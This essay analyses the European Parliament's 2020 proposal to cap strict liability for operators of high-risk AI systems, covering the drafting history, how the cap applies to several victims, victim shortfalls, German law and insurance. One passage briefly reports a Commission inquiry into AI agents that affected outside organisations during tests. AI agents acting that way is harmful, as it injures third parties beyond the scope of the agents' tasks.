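# Should strict liability for AI operators be capped?

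## The caps the European Parliament proposed in 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for an EU law on who pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages property. Operators of the riskiest systems would have been liable even when they were not at fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. The law was never adopted, but the debate over caps continued. Supporters argue that nobody can insure unlimited liability. Opponents reply that victims bear any losses above the cap, and that an operator whose liability is capped has less reason to prevent the largest accidents.

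Suppose a car's brakes suddenly fail, even though the owner had it serviced on time, and the car hits a cyclist. Under fault-based liability, the owner pays only for failing to take the care the law requires, so the cyclist gets nothing from this owner. Under strict liability, the owner must pay for the harm even without fault, because the owner put a dangerous machine on the road. Many European countries already apply strict liability to cars, hazardous activities and animals.

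A cap is a fixed maximum, set by law, on what a liable party must pay. If the cyclist needs €3 million of lifelong care and the cap is €2 million, the cyclist bears the remaining €1 million. Insurance policies also have maximums, but these limit only what the insurer pays. An owner with a €2 million policy and no liability cap would still owe the cyclist the remaining €1 million.

If the car hits several people at a bus stop, a per-person cap limits what each of them can receive, while a per-event cap limits the total paid to all of them. If their combined losses exceed the per-event cap, the law needs a rule for dividing the money. Pro-rata reduction does this by cutting every victim's payment by the same proportion until the total fits within the cap.

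### The draft regulation

The European Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it request a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which may decline. Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) makes such a request in a resolution with a complete draft regulation in its annex. Members adopted it on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the procedure. They were voting on the whole resolution, so the margin is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the caps. The Commission instead made its own proposal in September 2022, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the later file. It eventually withdrew that proposal, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability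 Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* reports.

The 2020 draft would have made two kinds of operator liable, and Parliament compared them to car owners because they control a risk. The frontend operator, such as a firm that delivers parcels by drone, has some control over the risk of the system's operation and benefits from that operation. The backend operator, such as the company that sends the drones their software updates, continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. The two would have been jointly and severally liable, so a victim could demand the whole sum from either. An operator that paid the victim in full could then recover a share from the other, according to how much control each had over the risk.

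Strict liability would have applied only to high-risk systems, which Parliament defined as autonomous systems with a significant potential to harm people at random and beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Parliament wanted an annex to list all such systems and the Commission to review the list at least every six months, but it left the annex blank. Under Article 4, the operator of a listed system would have been liable for any harm the system caused, even if the operator had exercised due diligence or the system had acted on its own. Force majeure, an overwhelming outside event, would have released the operator from liability, and a victim who helped to cause the accident would have received less. For unlisted systems, Parliament kept fault-based liability but would have presumed the operator to be at fault unless the operator proved otherwise.

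Article 5(1) caps the liability of an operator of a high-risk system at €2 million for death or harm to health or physical integrity, and at €1 million for property damage or "significant immaterial harm". By the latter, Parliament meant a serious and demonstrable impairment of someone's personal interests that leads to a verifiable economic loss. If the victim also has a contractual claim against the operator, the proposal excludes small claims under the €1 million cap, provisionally those below €500.

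Article 6 sets out what counts towards the €2 million. After a fatal accident, the operator must pay for the funeral, and for medical treatment, lost earnings and extra needs before death. Anyone the victim had a legal duty to support, including a child conceived but not yet born, receives maintenance for as long as a person of the victim's age could on average expect to live. A victim who survives can recover medical costs, lost earnings and any medically certified increase in needs, and has 30 years in which to claim. These are all financial losses. The article does not mention pain or grief, although for victims who survive it specifies only what compensation "shall include", which might leave room for more. Article 6(2), apparently by mistake, puts a surviving victim's injuries under the €1 million limit for property, while Article 5(1)(a) plainly puts them under the €2 million limit.

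Operators would also have needed compulsory liability insurance, modelled on motor insurance. Article 4(4) would have required the frontend operator to insure the system's operations and the backend operator to insure its services, with cover adequate to the amounts in Articles 5 and 6. An existing compulsory policy would have been enough if it covered those amounts. The same two figures therefore capped compensation and set the minimum insurance cover. An insurer pricing a policy would want to know whether the €2 million cap applied to each injured person or to everyone hurt in the accident combined.

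### One victim or all of them

The draft supports both answers. Two passages support a per-person cap. Article 5(1) sets €2 million as the maximum for harm to "an affected person", in the singular. In Recital 16, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, Parliament compared its caps with the ceiling in the Product Liability Directive, the EU's 1985 law on producers' liability for defective products, which a new directive replaced in 2024. Parliament wanted a much lower ceiling because its regulation concerned "the harm or damage of a single person resulting from a single operation", while the directive dealt with several products or a whole product line with the same defect.

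Article 5(2) applies the caps per event. If the same operation of the same system harms several people and their combined compensation exceeds "the maximum total amounts provided for in paragraph 1", each payment is reduced pro rata to bring the total within the caps.

Suppose a drone falls into a market and injures ten people, each of whom loses €500,000, for a total of €5 million. Under Article 5(2), the operator pays €2 million, so each victim receives €200,000 and bears the other €300,000. If the €2 million cap applied to each person instead, every victim would receive the full €500,000 and the operator would pay €5 million.

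More generally, if the victims' losses total T, and T is above €2 million, Article 5(2) gives a victim with loss L the amount L × €2 million / T. The payment to each victim then depends on how many others were harmed. Four people with losses of €500,000 each would reach the cap exactly and be compensated in full. A fifth with the same loss would reduce each person's payment to €400,000.

A court would probably have applied Article 5(2) as written, since recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The caps would then have applied per event, and the singular in Article 5(1) would have made a difference only when there was one victim. The provisions could also be reconciled by reading the "several persons" of Article 5(2) as the dependants of one dead victim, who would share that victim's €2 million, but this reading is strained. The clause concerns persons who themselves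 "suffer harm or damage" from the operation, and Article 6 treats dependants' maintenance as part of the compensation for the dead person.

Even then, it would matter what counts as one event. Article 3 defines ten terms, but not "operation". A drone crash is easy to count as one event. But if a traffic management system sends the same faulty signal to forty junctions in an hour, and cars collide at six of them, it is unclear whether the victims would share one maximum or claim against six.

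The European Parliament's summary gives the two maximums for "an affected person" but leaves out the pro-rata rule, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the problem.

### How €10 million became €2 million

The contradiction seems to have arisen in editing. The Legal Affairs Committee had appointed Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, as rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and guides it through Parliament. Voss (2020), in *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, proposed a maximum total of €10 million for death of or injury to "one or several persons" and €2 million for property damage, in each case for harm caused by the same operation of the same system. These caps clearly applied per event, and the pro-rata clause was meant to divide them among claimants. Voss already thought that the ceiling should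 be much lower than in product liability, because a single operation is smaller in scale than a defective product line, but gave no calculation to support the €10 million figure.

Unlike the final text, Voss's draft made only the "deployer" liable, meaning the person who decides on the system's use, and left backend operators to the rules for producers. Its annex listed five types of high-risk system: drones, vehicles at the two highest levels of automation, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. Most of these can hit people, so the comparison with a car owner (or, in Voss's version, a pet owner) is easy to follow. The annex that Parliament adopted is blank, so nobody can say which accidents the final figures were for.

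Six shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate on a report for the other political groups, appear in the file kept by Parltrack, a public database of the Parliament's proceedings. Three of them wanted softer caps or none:

- Emmanuel Maurel, of the Left group, wanted the regulation to set only "indicative" amounts and asked for the deletion of the pro-rata clause. In Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2014(INL)* there is also an argument from safety: a regime that guarantees full compensation obliges developers and producers to pay more attention to the security of their systems.
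- Sergey Lagodinsky, of the Greens, proposed to delete both caps and the pro-rata clause and to let national rules determine the damages, as the amendments in Parltrack show.
- Evelyne Gebhardt, of the Socialists and Democrats, wanted a rule that operators "shall fully compensate" for any harm or damage, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)*.

The lower figures came from Javier Nart, a Spanish member who sat with the liberal Renew Europe group. Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)* includes two entries that replace ten million with two and two million with one, both without explanation. Nart's version of the article still covered "one or several persons", so the smaller sums would have had to cover everyone hurt in the event. But another of his amendments added the words about "the damage of a single person" to the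 recital. His proposals therefore treated the cap from the start both as a total for everyone hurt and as a limit for each person.

By late September the committee had a compromise. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high-risk technologies...* described it as setting compensation of up to €2 million for death of or harm to "an individual". A comparison of the versions suggests that the negotiators took Nart's figures and recital, rewrote Article 5(1) in the singular, and kept Voss's pro-rata clause word for word. That clause still refers to the "maximum total amounts" in paragraph 1, although paragraph 1 no longer contains the word "total".

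The record shows where the lower figures came from but not why the committee accepted them. When the committee voted on 1 October, Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quoted the group's negotiator, Liesje Schreinemacher, on "the right balance" between consumers' rights to compensation and the EU's competitive position. Schreinemacher did not mention the amounts. Nart's other amendments call for a "strictly proportionate approach" to small firms and start-ups and point to insurers' lack of data on AI risks. These amendments suggest a motive, but connecting them to the caps is guesswork.

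The negotiators may not have thought of the change as a cut. If the new limits applied to each person, an accident with more than five badly injured victims could have cost the operator more than Voss's €10 million. But the maximum fell by four-fifths, to €2 million, under Article 5(2). The ten people in the market would have collected their full €500,000 each under Voss's draft. If each had lost €3 million, they would have received €1 million each under Voss's draft and €2 million each under a per-person cap. The text that Parliament adopted would have given them €200,000 each in both cases if a court applied Article 5(2).

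### Money above the cap

Nart also proposed the sentence in recital 5 in which Parliament declared that victims of AI systems need "a right to redress and to full compensation". This is hard to reconcile with the caps, because a victim whose losses exceeded the cap could have been fully compensated only through another legal claim or a public fund.

In addition to the capped claim, Article 2(3) would have preserved claims against the operator under contracts and under the rules on product liability, consumer protection, anti-discrimination, labour and environmental protection. Voss's draft had mentioned only contracts, and the longer list came from one of Lagodinsky's amendments. A passenger in a driverless taxi might therefore have sued on the contract for losses above the cap, and Article 2(2) would have voided any contract term that took away the passenger's rights under the regulation.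 A pedestrian hit by the taxi would have had no contract to sue on. Parliament expected most claims to come from people in the pedestrian's position, whom the contract exception would hardly have helped.

The list in Article 2(3) does not include ordinary fault claims. If the list is complete, the ten victims could not use national negligence law to recover the rest of their losses, even if the drone operator had skipped maintenance for months. The same cap would apply to careless and careful operators. Parliament's wish for full harmonisation across the EU gives some support to reading the list as complete.

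The cap probably did not limit negligence claims under national law. Article 5(1) limits what an operator owes "under this Regulation", and those claims arise outside it. Parliament also wrote that it was not replacing existing liability regimes, and that people should have the same level of protection whether or not AI caused the harm. The strongest argument comes from Article 9, which leaves the amount of compensation for unlisted systems to national law, with no European maximum. If the cap also blocked negligence claims over listed systems, a negligent operator would owe less for running a dangerous system than for running one considered less risky. Parliament probably did not want this, but victims would have had to go to court to find out whether the cap applied to their negligence claims.

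Product liability raises a similar difficulty. Article 2(3) preserves product liability claims, and a backend operator that also qualifies as a producer is liable under the Product Liability Directive. But under Article 11 the regulation prevails over the directive where the producer is also the only operator or a frontend operator. If "prevails" means that the directive no longer applies, people injured by a defective delivery robot would have only the capped claim against a company that both built and operated it. If one firm had built the robot and another had operated it, they could have claimed from the operator up to the cap and from the producer under the directive. Lagodinsky proposed, in an amendment recorded by Parltrack, that the regulation should prevail only where it protected victims at least as well as the directive, but the adopted text does not include this condition.

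For the largest accidents, Parliament looked to national public money. It rejected a publicly funded compensation mechanism at Union level as a way of filling gaps in insurance, but Recital 22 of the resolution encourages Member States to set up special funds, for a limited period, after an event with collective damages in which compensation "significantly exceeds" the maximum amounts. Voss had compared this to a large terrorist attack, after which governments had created such funds before. The recital is not binding, so a government could have declined to set up a fund, or set one up and paid only part of the losses. A disaster that leaves ten people with €3 million in unpaid losses between them may be too small for a government to act.

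## Whether caps leave victims short

The argument that caps leave victims short has three premises: a person injured by an AI system should recover the whole loss, some losses exceed the cap, and nothing else reliably pays the rest. If all three are true, the 2020 caps would have left some victims undercompensated. Defenders of caps can reply that many of those victims previously could not prove their claims, so they would be better off even with a payment capped at €2 million.

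### The principle of full compensation

European private law normally aims to put victims back in the position they were in before the accident. In *AI and Civil Liability*, Galbois-Lehalle (2021) objected that this principle is universal and that Parliament's caps contradicted it. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, had made the same objection to an older cap. The 1985 Product Liability Directive let member states set a limit, of no less than €70 million, on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. In *Product Liability 2.0* (2020), published in May 2020, five months before Parliament's vote, BEUC asked the EU to abolish this option because damage should "always be fully compensated".

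But the principle of full compensation determines how much a liable person must pay, not who should be liable. Lawyers do not usually say the principle is breached when a careful car owner owes an injured cyclist nothing. If a legislature then makes the owner strictly liable for up to €2 million, the cyclist is closer to full compensation than before.

Critics make a stronger case when they compare victims with each other. Galbois-Lehalle pointed out that because the caps covered only high-risk systems, the victim of a lower-risk system in a country with generous rules, such as France or Belgium, could recover losses that the victim of a high-risk system could not.

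Part of this inequality would remain even if victims of systems listed as high-risk could still sue for negligence under national law, because the draft presumed fault only for unlisted systems. Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, described the regime for unlisted systems as rather strict, since operators apparently had to show that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed every update. A victim of a listed system who wanted money above the cap would have had to prove fault under national law, and so would have faced a heavier burden of proof than a victim of a less dangerous system.

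A system could also have moved from the unlisted group to the listed one. The European Parliament recommended strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm, and wanted any later listing to apply retroactively from the first proven incident. An early victim with a good, uncapped claim based on presumed fault might then have ended up with a certain but capped one. Galbois-Lehalle noted that the draft's articles did not include this recommendation, and asked whether two incidents would count as repetition.

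BEUC's *Adapting Civil Liability Rules to the New Digital Technologies* (2022) rejects any use of risk categories in liability law. BEUC argues that liability rules mostly matter after damage has happened, and that a system regulators consider low-risk can still do very significant damage. The paper criticises Parliament's idea of an "operator", which might include consumers, but does not discuss the caps.

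### The cost of a severe injury

Someone paralysed from the neck down may need care around the clock. At an assumed €20 an hour, that costs about €175,000 a year. A payment of €2 million, invested at 2% above inflation, would provide about €64,000 a year for fifty years. Covering the full cost of care over that period would take about €5.5 million, invested on the same terms. That excludes compensation for medical treatment and lost earnings, which Parliament's draft put under the same cap.

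American figures are similar. In 2020 the US National Spinal Cord Injury Statistical Center put the average lifetime health and living costs at about $5.1 million for a 25-year-old with high tetraplegia (paralysis from an injury near the top of the neck) and about $2.5 million for a 25-year-old with paraplegia. Neither figure includes lost wages. Medical prices are higher in the United States than in most of Europe, and older victims need fewer years of care, but the costs of a serious spinal injury to a young person could clearly exceed €2 million.

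A €2 million cap affects only the few victims with very large losses. Compensation fails far more often for other reasons, which affect many people with modest losses. BEUC cites Commission findings from 2018 that, in four out of five cases, consumers did not claim under the Product Liability Directive because their damage fell below its €500 threshold. Difficulties in proving the defect or its link with the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims.

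The victim would not always bear the whole shortfall. In much of Europe, public health and social insurers pay for treatment and some care, then try to recover the money from whoever is liable. A cap limits what they can recover and may leave too little to pay both the victim and the insurer. Where a statute limits damages, section 116 of Book X of Germany's Social Code gives the victim priority over the social insurer, so much of the loss above the cap falls on the people who pay contributions. Victims still lose whatever social insurance does not cover, which may include a large part of a high earner's income.

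### One maximum for many victims

An accident with many victims can exhaust a per-event cap even if nobody needs lifelong care. Suppose a driverless bus crashes and forty passengers each lose €300,000, for a total of €12 million. Under the 2020 draft's pro-rata rule, each would receive €50,000 from the capped claim, although they might recover more under their contracts.

Germany also caps strict liability for vehicles, but for commercial passenger transport, section 12 of its Road Traffic Act raises the maximum by €600,000 for every passenger killed or injured after the eighth. The basic cap for an automated vehicle is €10 million, so the forty passengers could claim up to €29.2 million between them and would recover their losses in full.

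Parliament justified a low cap by pointing to the small scale of a single operation. That reasoning suits a company that runs one cleaning robot, but it is less convincing for a backend operator, whose faulty update can reach every vehicle in a fleet.

Wendehorst feared too much liability for economic loss without physical injury. If an AI system on the high-risk list gave an employer sound advice to reject a job applicant, the applicant could still have claimed for the lost salary, because the draft required only that the system had caused the loss. Wendehorst called the situations in which operators would owe compensation "potentially endless". A per-event cap would not have solved this, because a recruitment system makes thousands of separate decisions, each with its own maximum. Wendehorst considered making liability depend instead on a breach of the law, such as using a prohibited AI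 practice.

### A capped claim against an uncapped one

Defenders of caps can present them as a trade in which victims give up damages above the cap but no longer have to prove fault. Suppose a victim's loss is L, the cap is C, and the victim has a probability p of proving fault. If L is larger than C, a capped strict liability claim pays C, while an uncapped fault claim pays pL on average. The capped claim is worth more whenever p is below C/L.

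If a victim loses €3 million and the cap is €2 million, the capped claim is worth more on average than an uncapped fault claim unless the chance of proving fault exceeds two thirds. The threshold falls to 36% for the €5.5 million of care described above, and to one in six for the forty bus passengers. A severely injured person might accept the capped claim even when the chance of proving fault is above the threshold, to avoid years of litigation, because care has to be paid for from the first day.

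Victims do better still if they can bring both claims. They receive the capped amount C with certainty and have a chance p of recovering the rest of their loss L, so on average they recover C + p(L − C), which is never less than either claim is worth alone. With a €2 million cap and a 30% chance of proving fault, a person who has lost €3 million can expect €2.3 million from both claims, compared with €0.9 million from the fault claim alone.

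Nobody knows what p would be for autonomous systems. The 53% figure BEUC cites describes the reasons for rejections, so it does not show how often claims fail, and it concerns defects rather than fault. Still, the European Parliament expected strangers injured in public places to face "severe difficulties to prove fault", and gave this as a reason for strict liability. If that is right, most victims would gain from a capped claim, but few could prove fault to recover losses above the cap. If the operator took proper care and the system failed anyway, there is no fault to prove, so the operator owes nothing beyond the cap.

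Victims whose losses exceed an operator's cap might recover the rest from the producer through a product liability claim. Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, thought Parliament was misguided to concentrate on users, because manufacturers determine how safe AI systems are. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives the example of a traffic accident victim who can claim against the driver for fault, the producer for a defect and the owner under strict liability. But the victim must prove the defect, and the 1985 product liability directive did not protect businesses or cover damage to property for professional use, so the owner of a shop wrecked by a delivery robot would have had no claim under it.

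The history of product liability also makes it hard to argue that strict liability must be capped. The 1985 directive made producers liable without fault, and only some member states used the option to cap that liability. France compensates most traffic victims without proof of fault and sets no maximum for injuries. The comparison with producers is imperfect, because someone suing a producer must prove a defect, while someone suing the operator of a high-risk AI system would only have had to show that the system caused the harm. A legislature might reasonably offer less money for an easier claim, but a €2 million cap is far below the €70 million minimum for a product liability cap.

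### Germany's caps for automated vehicles

German traffic law combines a capped strict claim with an uncapped fault claim. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, usually the person who runs it at their own expense, strictly liable. Section 12 ordinarily caps this liability at €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one event and €1 million for property damage. The Act also makes the driver liable, up to the same caps, unless the driver proves they were not at fault. Section 16 preserves wider liability under other federal laws, so a victim who proves negligence under the Civil Code can recover losses above the caps.

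In 2017 the German parliament doubled the caps to €10 million and €2 million for accidents caused by highly or fully automated driving, as the reinsurer Gen Re reported at the time. It otherwise kept the existing system. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had recommended making manufacturers strictly liable under the Act as well, but parliament did not adopt the recommendation. A 2021 law extended the higher caps to autonomous vehicles.

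Doubling the cap makes sense if more victims have to rely on the capped claim. When a person drives badly, the victim can sue that driver for negligence without any cap. When software is driving, the person in the car is less likely to be at fault, and a driverless car has no driver to sue. More victims then depend on the keeper's strict liability, so a cap that was tolerable for ordinary cars leaves more of them short. The €5.5 million care bill would exceed the ordinary German cap but fit under the higher one. If a car can be driven either way, the outcome of a very large claim may depend on whether the software or the driver caused the crash.

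Voss may have taken the original €10 million and €2 million caps from German law, although the draft does not say so. Parliament's regulation, with its lower caps, might have reduced the protection that German victims already had. Under Article 4(5), the regulation would have prevailed over national law if the two classified an AI system differently for strict liability. If the Commission had put automated vehicles on the list, a keeper who owed up to €10 million under German law might have owed only €2 million under the regulation. The wording is unclear, though, and a court might have let the German claim stand. Wagner criticised the draft more generally for dividing national systems of strict liability.

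### Why the Commission proposed no caps

Before making its own proposals in September 2022, the Commission compared three options for AI liability. It could make claims easier to prove, do this and also introduce strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile (possibly with compulsory insurance), or make claims easier to prove now and review strict liability later. It chose the third. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023). The directive would have left the amount of damages to national law. It would also have kept liability fault-based, so there would have been no strict operator liability to cap.

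According to the impact assessment, the AI systems most likely to strain liability rules were mostly not yet on the market, and no court had decided a case that showed the problem. This helps to explain the delay, because a legislature would have had little basis for choosing which operators to make strictly liable or for setting a cap. The Commission also wanted victims of AI to have the same level of protection as victims of other technologies. A special cap for AI would have been hard to reconcile with that aim in countries where other strict liability had a higher cap or none.

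On the same day, the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. The directive abolished the €500 threshold and the option of a national cap. BEUC had requested both changes in 2020 and had argued that the cap distributed risk unfairly when identical products with the same defect injured many people. Parliament had measured its own cap against the one the directive abolished.

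BEUC was much less satisfied with the rules for services. In *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot*, a statement issued on the day of the proposals, it objected that consumers harmed by an AI service would have to prove the operator's fault, which the opacity of these systems made "de facto impossible". The lack of a cap would do little to help these consumers if they could not win a case.

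### The rules from December 2026

The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims therefore lost the directive's easier rules of proof and its promised review of strict liability. That July, a study for Parliament called for a strict liability regime, as Inside Privacy reported, but the Commission has not proposed one.

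The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defective AI system claim from its manufacturer without a cap. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the old rules, including national caps such as Germany's €85 million. The new directive still limits compensation to natural persons, and manufacturers are not liable for products they have not yet placed on the market or put into service.

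That last limit matters when AI systems cause harm during testing. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast on the liability debate, the European Commission was looking in October 2026 into reported incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had affected outside organisations during tests. A company harmed in this way would usually have to rely on national law, which in many countries requires proof of fault. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law, naming Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak.

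Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, maintained at a summit in Dublin that month that the EU's AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act sets safety obligations, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking them. Fines may prevent some accidents, but they do not go to the victims. If the Commission returns to strict liability for operators, it will have to decide again whether to cap it.

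## Whether insurers need a cap

Under the Parliament's 2020 draft, €2 million was both the most an operator could owe for injuries and the amount of cover it had to buy. Supporters of caps think the two belong together. Their argument has four steps:

1. Operators of dangerous AI systems need liability insurance, because a single accident could ruin them.
2. Insurers sell cover only if they know the largest loss they could have to pay.
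3. Only a legal cap tells them what that loss is.
4. Without a cap, therefore, premiums become prohibitive or cover disappears, and useful systems stay off the market.

Most small operators need insurance, although a large company can pay ordinary claims out of its own funds. But insurers can know their largest possible loss without a legal cap, because they normally set that limit themselves when they write the policy.

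### What a policy limit leaves for a cap to do

With a €2 million policy limit, an insurer pays at most €2 million for an accident, however much the operator owes. Many policies also limit the total the insurer will pay in a year.

An annual policy limit can protect the insurer better than a legal cap. Suppose a faulty update makes a thousand delivery robots run into pedestrians on the same day. If a court treated each collision as a separate operation, the 2020 caps would have allowed up to €2 billion in injury claims, while a policy with an annual limit of €20 million would pay no more than that.

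An insurer can still end up paying more than the policy limit. It often pays legal costs on top of the limit, and these are higher when lawyers are fighting over €10 million than over €2 million. In many American states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle within the limit may have to pay the whole judgment. Insurers therefore have reason to prefer capped liability, but this falls well short of showing that they cannot do business without a cap.

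A cap does not make a given policy much cheaper either, because the policy already limits what the insurer pays. The insurer's average yearly payout is the chance of an accident that year times the average loss, with each loss counted only up to the policy limit. Suppose an operator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident each year, and nine accidents in ten cost €500,000 while the tenth costs €10 million. A policy with a €2 million limit then costs the insurer €650 a year on average, before expenses and profit, whether or not the law caps liability at €2 million.

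Cover for the whole loss would cost €1,450. The extra €800 is the average yearly cost of losses above €2 million, which the operator must bear or insure against if there is no cap. A cap makes it cheaper for the operator to insure its full liability because the victims bear those losses.

The cap therefore mainly protects the operator's own assets. This could matter a great deal to a small firm that would otherwise never send a robot onto the street, and a legislature might decide that the robot is worth having. But that argument for a cap does not depend on what insurers need to know, and it means subsidising a useful activity at the expense of the people it injures most severely.

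A cap also lets compulsory insurance cover the operator's whole liability, as in the 2020 draft, which makes it easier for the operator to plan. But victims gain nothing from this. If the law required the same €2 million of cover but left liability uncapped, victims would receive the same money from the insurer and could still pursue the operator for the rest. Even if the operator had no assets, victims would be no worse off than under the cap.

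### The uncertainty that remains

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often accidents will happen and how much each will cost. A cap helps only with estimating the cost. If the operator in the example really has a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident, the €2 million policy costs the insurer an average of €6,500 a year instead of €650. With or without a cap, an insurer with no accident record to go on cannot tell which figure is right.

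A low cap reduces how much an insurer loses if it underestimates the risk, which is the best insurability argument for a cap. An insurer that fears this mistake might refuse to cover €50 million but agree to cover €2 million. However, it can limit its exposure without a legal cap by selling a small policy, then offer larger ones as it learns more.

Insurers also have to predict how courts will apply the law. The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies argued in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that any deterrent effect of liability on new technology is stronger while the rules are unresolved. It thought a specific statute at least marks out the risks and so helps make them insurable. Clear strict liability has this benefit with or without a cap.

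*The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), an article in an insurance journal, argues that recent EU rules could make AI risks harder to foresee by adding legal and causal uncertainties. It also warns of adverse selection, in which the riskiest firms are the most eager to buy cover. A cap would not help insurers tell those firms from careful ones.

### Motor insurance as a test

Motor insurance, the model for Parliament's insurance duty, shows how compulsory cover can work without a cap on liability. *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, a summary on the EU's official legal website EUR-Lex, lists the minimum cover that the Motor Insurance Directive requires. For injuries, the minimum is €6.45 million per accident, however many people are hurt, or €1.3 million per injured person. For property damage, it is €1.3 million per accident.

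These are minimums for insurance, and Member States may require more, as the European Parliament noted in its summary of the 2021 revision. The directive leaves liability and the award of compensation to national law. A driver can therefore owe more than the policy pays, as a negligent driver in Germany can. Parliament took this kind of figure from motor law, where it sets the minimum insurance cover, and made its own figure for AI operators a cap on liability as well.

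How the sums compare depends on the ambiguity in the 2020 draft:

| | Minimum motor cover | Parliament's 2020 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries, everyone hurt in one accident | €6.45 million | €2 million, under Article 5(2) |
| Injuries, each person | €1.3 million, as an alternative | €2 million, if the cap applied per person |
| Property damage | €1.3 million per accident | €1 million |

If the €2 million had to cover everyone injured, a drone operator's maximum liability for injuries was less than a third of the per-accident minimum for a car. The ten people the drone injured in the market lost €5 million between them. Either motor formula would have covered all of it, but under Article 5(2) they would have received 40%. The cap would have compared well with the motor sums only if it applied per person, since €2 million is more than the €1.3 million alternative.

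Uncapped liability does not by itself make a risk uninsurable. Insurers sell motor policies throughout the EU, including in countries that do not cap drivers' liability. Britain requires motor policies to cover injuries to other people without limit, and insurers sell those too, passing part of the largest claims on to reinsurers.

Defenders of caps can object that motor insurers have decades of accident records and millions of customers, while insurers of delivery robots have neither. This is a fair reason to expect higher premiums and smaller policies for robots. But insurers mainly need to know how often the robots will injure people, and a cap would not help them find out. A legislature could instead require modest cover at first and raise the minimum as claims data accumulate. The motor directive already provides for its minimum sums to be reviewed against inflation at least every five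 years.

### What the EU's advisers and insurers recommended

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave caps limited support. It observed that legislators often combine strict liability with caps, partly to balance the operator's heavier burden, and that they often justify the caps as a way to make the risk insurable. However, none of the group's 34 key findings recommends a cap.

The group was also cautious about compulsory insurance. If nobody will insure an unfamiliar risk, requiring proof of insurance can amount to banning the technology. The group thought a regularly adjusted cap might "in part" remedy this, and it also suggested letting operators provide other financial security instead of insurance. It considered compulsory cover most suitable for frequent or severe harm that operators were unlikely to be able to pay for themselves. Faure (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence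 and Compulsory Insurance*, similarly argued that the law should require financial security only where an activity may cause serious damage and could lead to insolvency.

The group's point about bans is the strongest argument for a cap. If a law requires operators to insure everything they could owe, it has to limit what they can owe, because otherwise nobody could comply. Motor insurance law avoids this problem by requiring only a fixed amount of cover.

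Parliament adopted a single pair of caps for every high-risk system, but its own adviser had initially favoured caps proportionate to the risks of each technology. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee completed three months before Parliament's vote, called caps useful and appropriate alongside strict liability, especially when the liable party can manage the risk through insurance. But Bertolini wrote that a single figure for all technologies could leave victims badly undercompensated, and might be unconstitutional where the harm violated fundamental rights.

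Bertolini also warned that compulsory insurance could hold back technologies for which insurers had little data or few potential customers. For these cases, Bertolini suggested considering a no-fault compensation fund, typically combined with caps. Taxes or fees on producers, service providers or users could finance the fund, as could public spending. Victims under such a scheme face a cap but get automatic payment from the fund in exchange. The 2020 draft offered them no such fund for ordinary accidents.

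By 2025 Bertolini had turned against caps. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), the study that urged Parliament to return to strict liability, argued that the law should not limit damages by amount. A cap of two million euros might be far too high for a smart-home device and "absolutely inadequate" for a driverless car accident with several victims. A cap that is too low is the more serious problem because it leaves injured people with unpaid losses. One that is too high takes nothing from victims, although operators of harmless devices might have to buy more insurance than they need.

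The 2025 study still relies on insurance. Bertolini expected a single, clearly identified operator to be able to estimate its exposure, insure against it and pass the premium on to customers, more easily if they had few alternatives. On this view, operators and insurers mainly need to know who is liable, and for what. The 2020 draft was vague about who was liable, since several firms could count as operators of the same system, and each might have had to insure against the same accident.

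In another study from 2020, the Parliament's research service estimated that EU action on AI liability could add €54.8 billion to the economy by 2030 through more research and development, or as much as €498.3 billion if wider effects are included, according to *EPRS’s New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*. This appears to help the case for legislation, but the estimates cover EU action on liability as a whole and don't show how much of the benefit, if any, would come from a cap.

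Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurers' associations, called for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, arguing that it would cause legal uncertainty and discourage technological development. It wanted the EU to wait to see how the new Product Liability Directive worked. That directive abolishes national caps on producers' liability, so Insurance Europe's position is hard to reconcile with the idea that insurers cannot operate without a cap. But the position does not amount to support for uncapped strict liability for operators, which the withdrawn proposal did not contain.

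### The market for AI insurance

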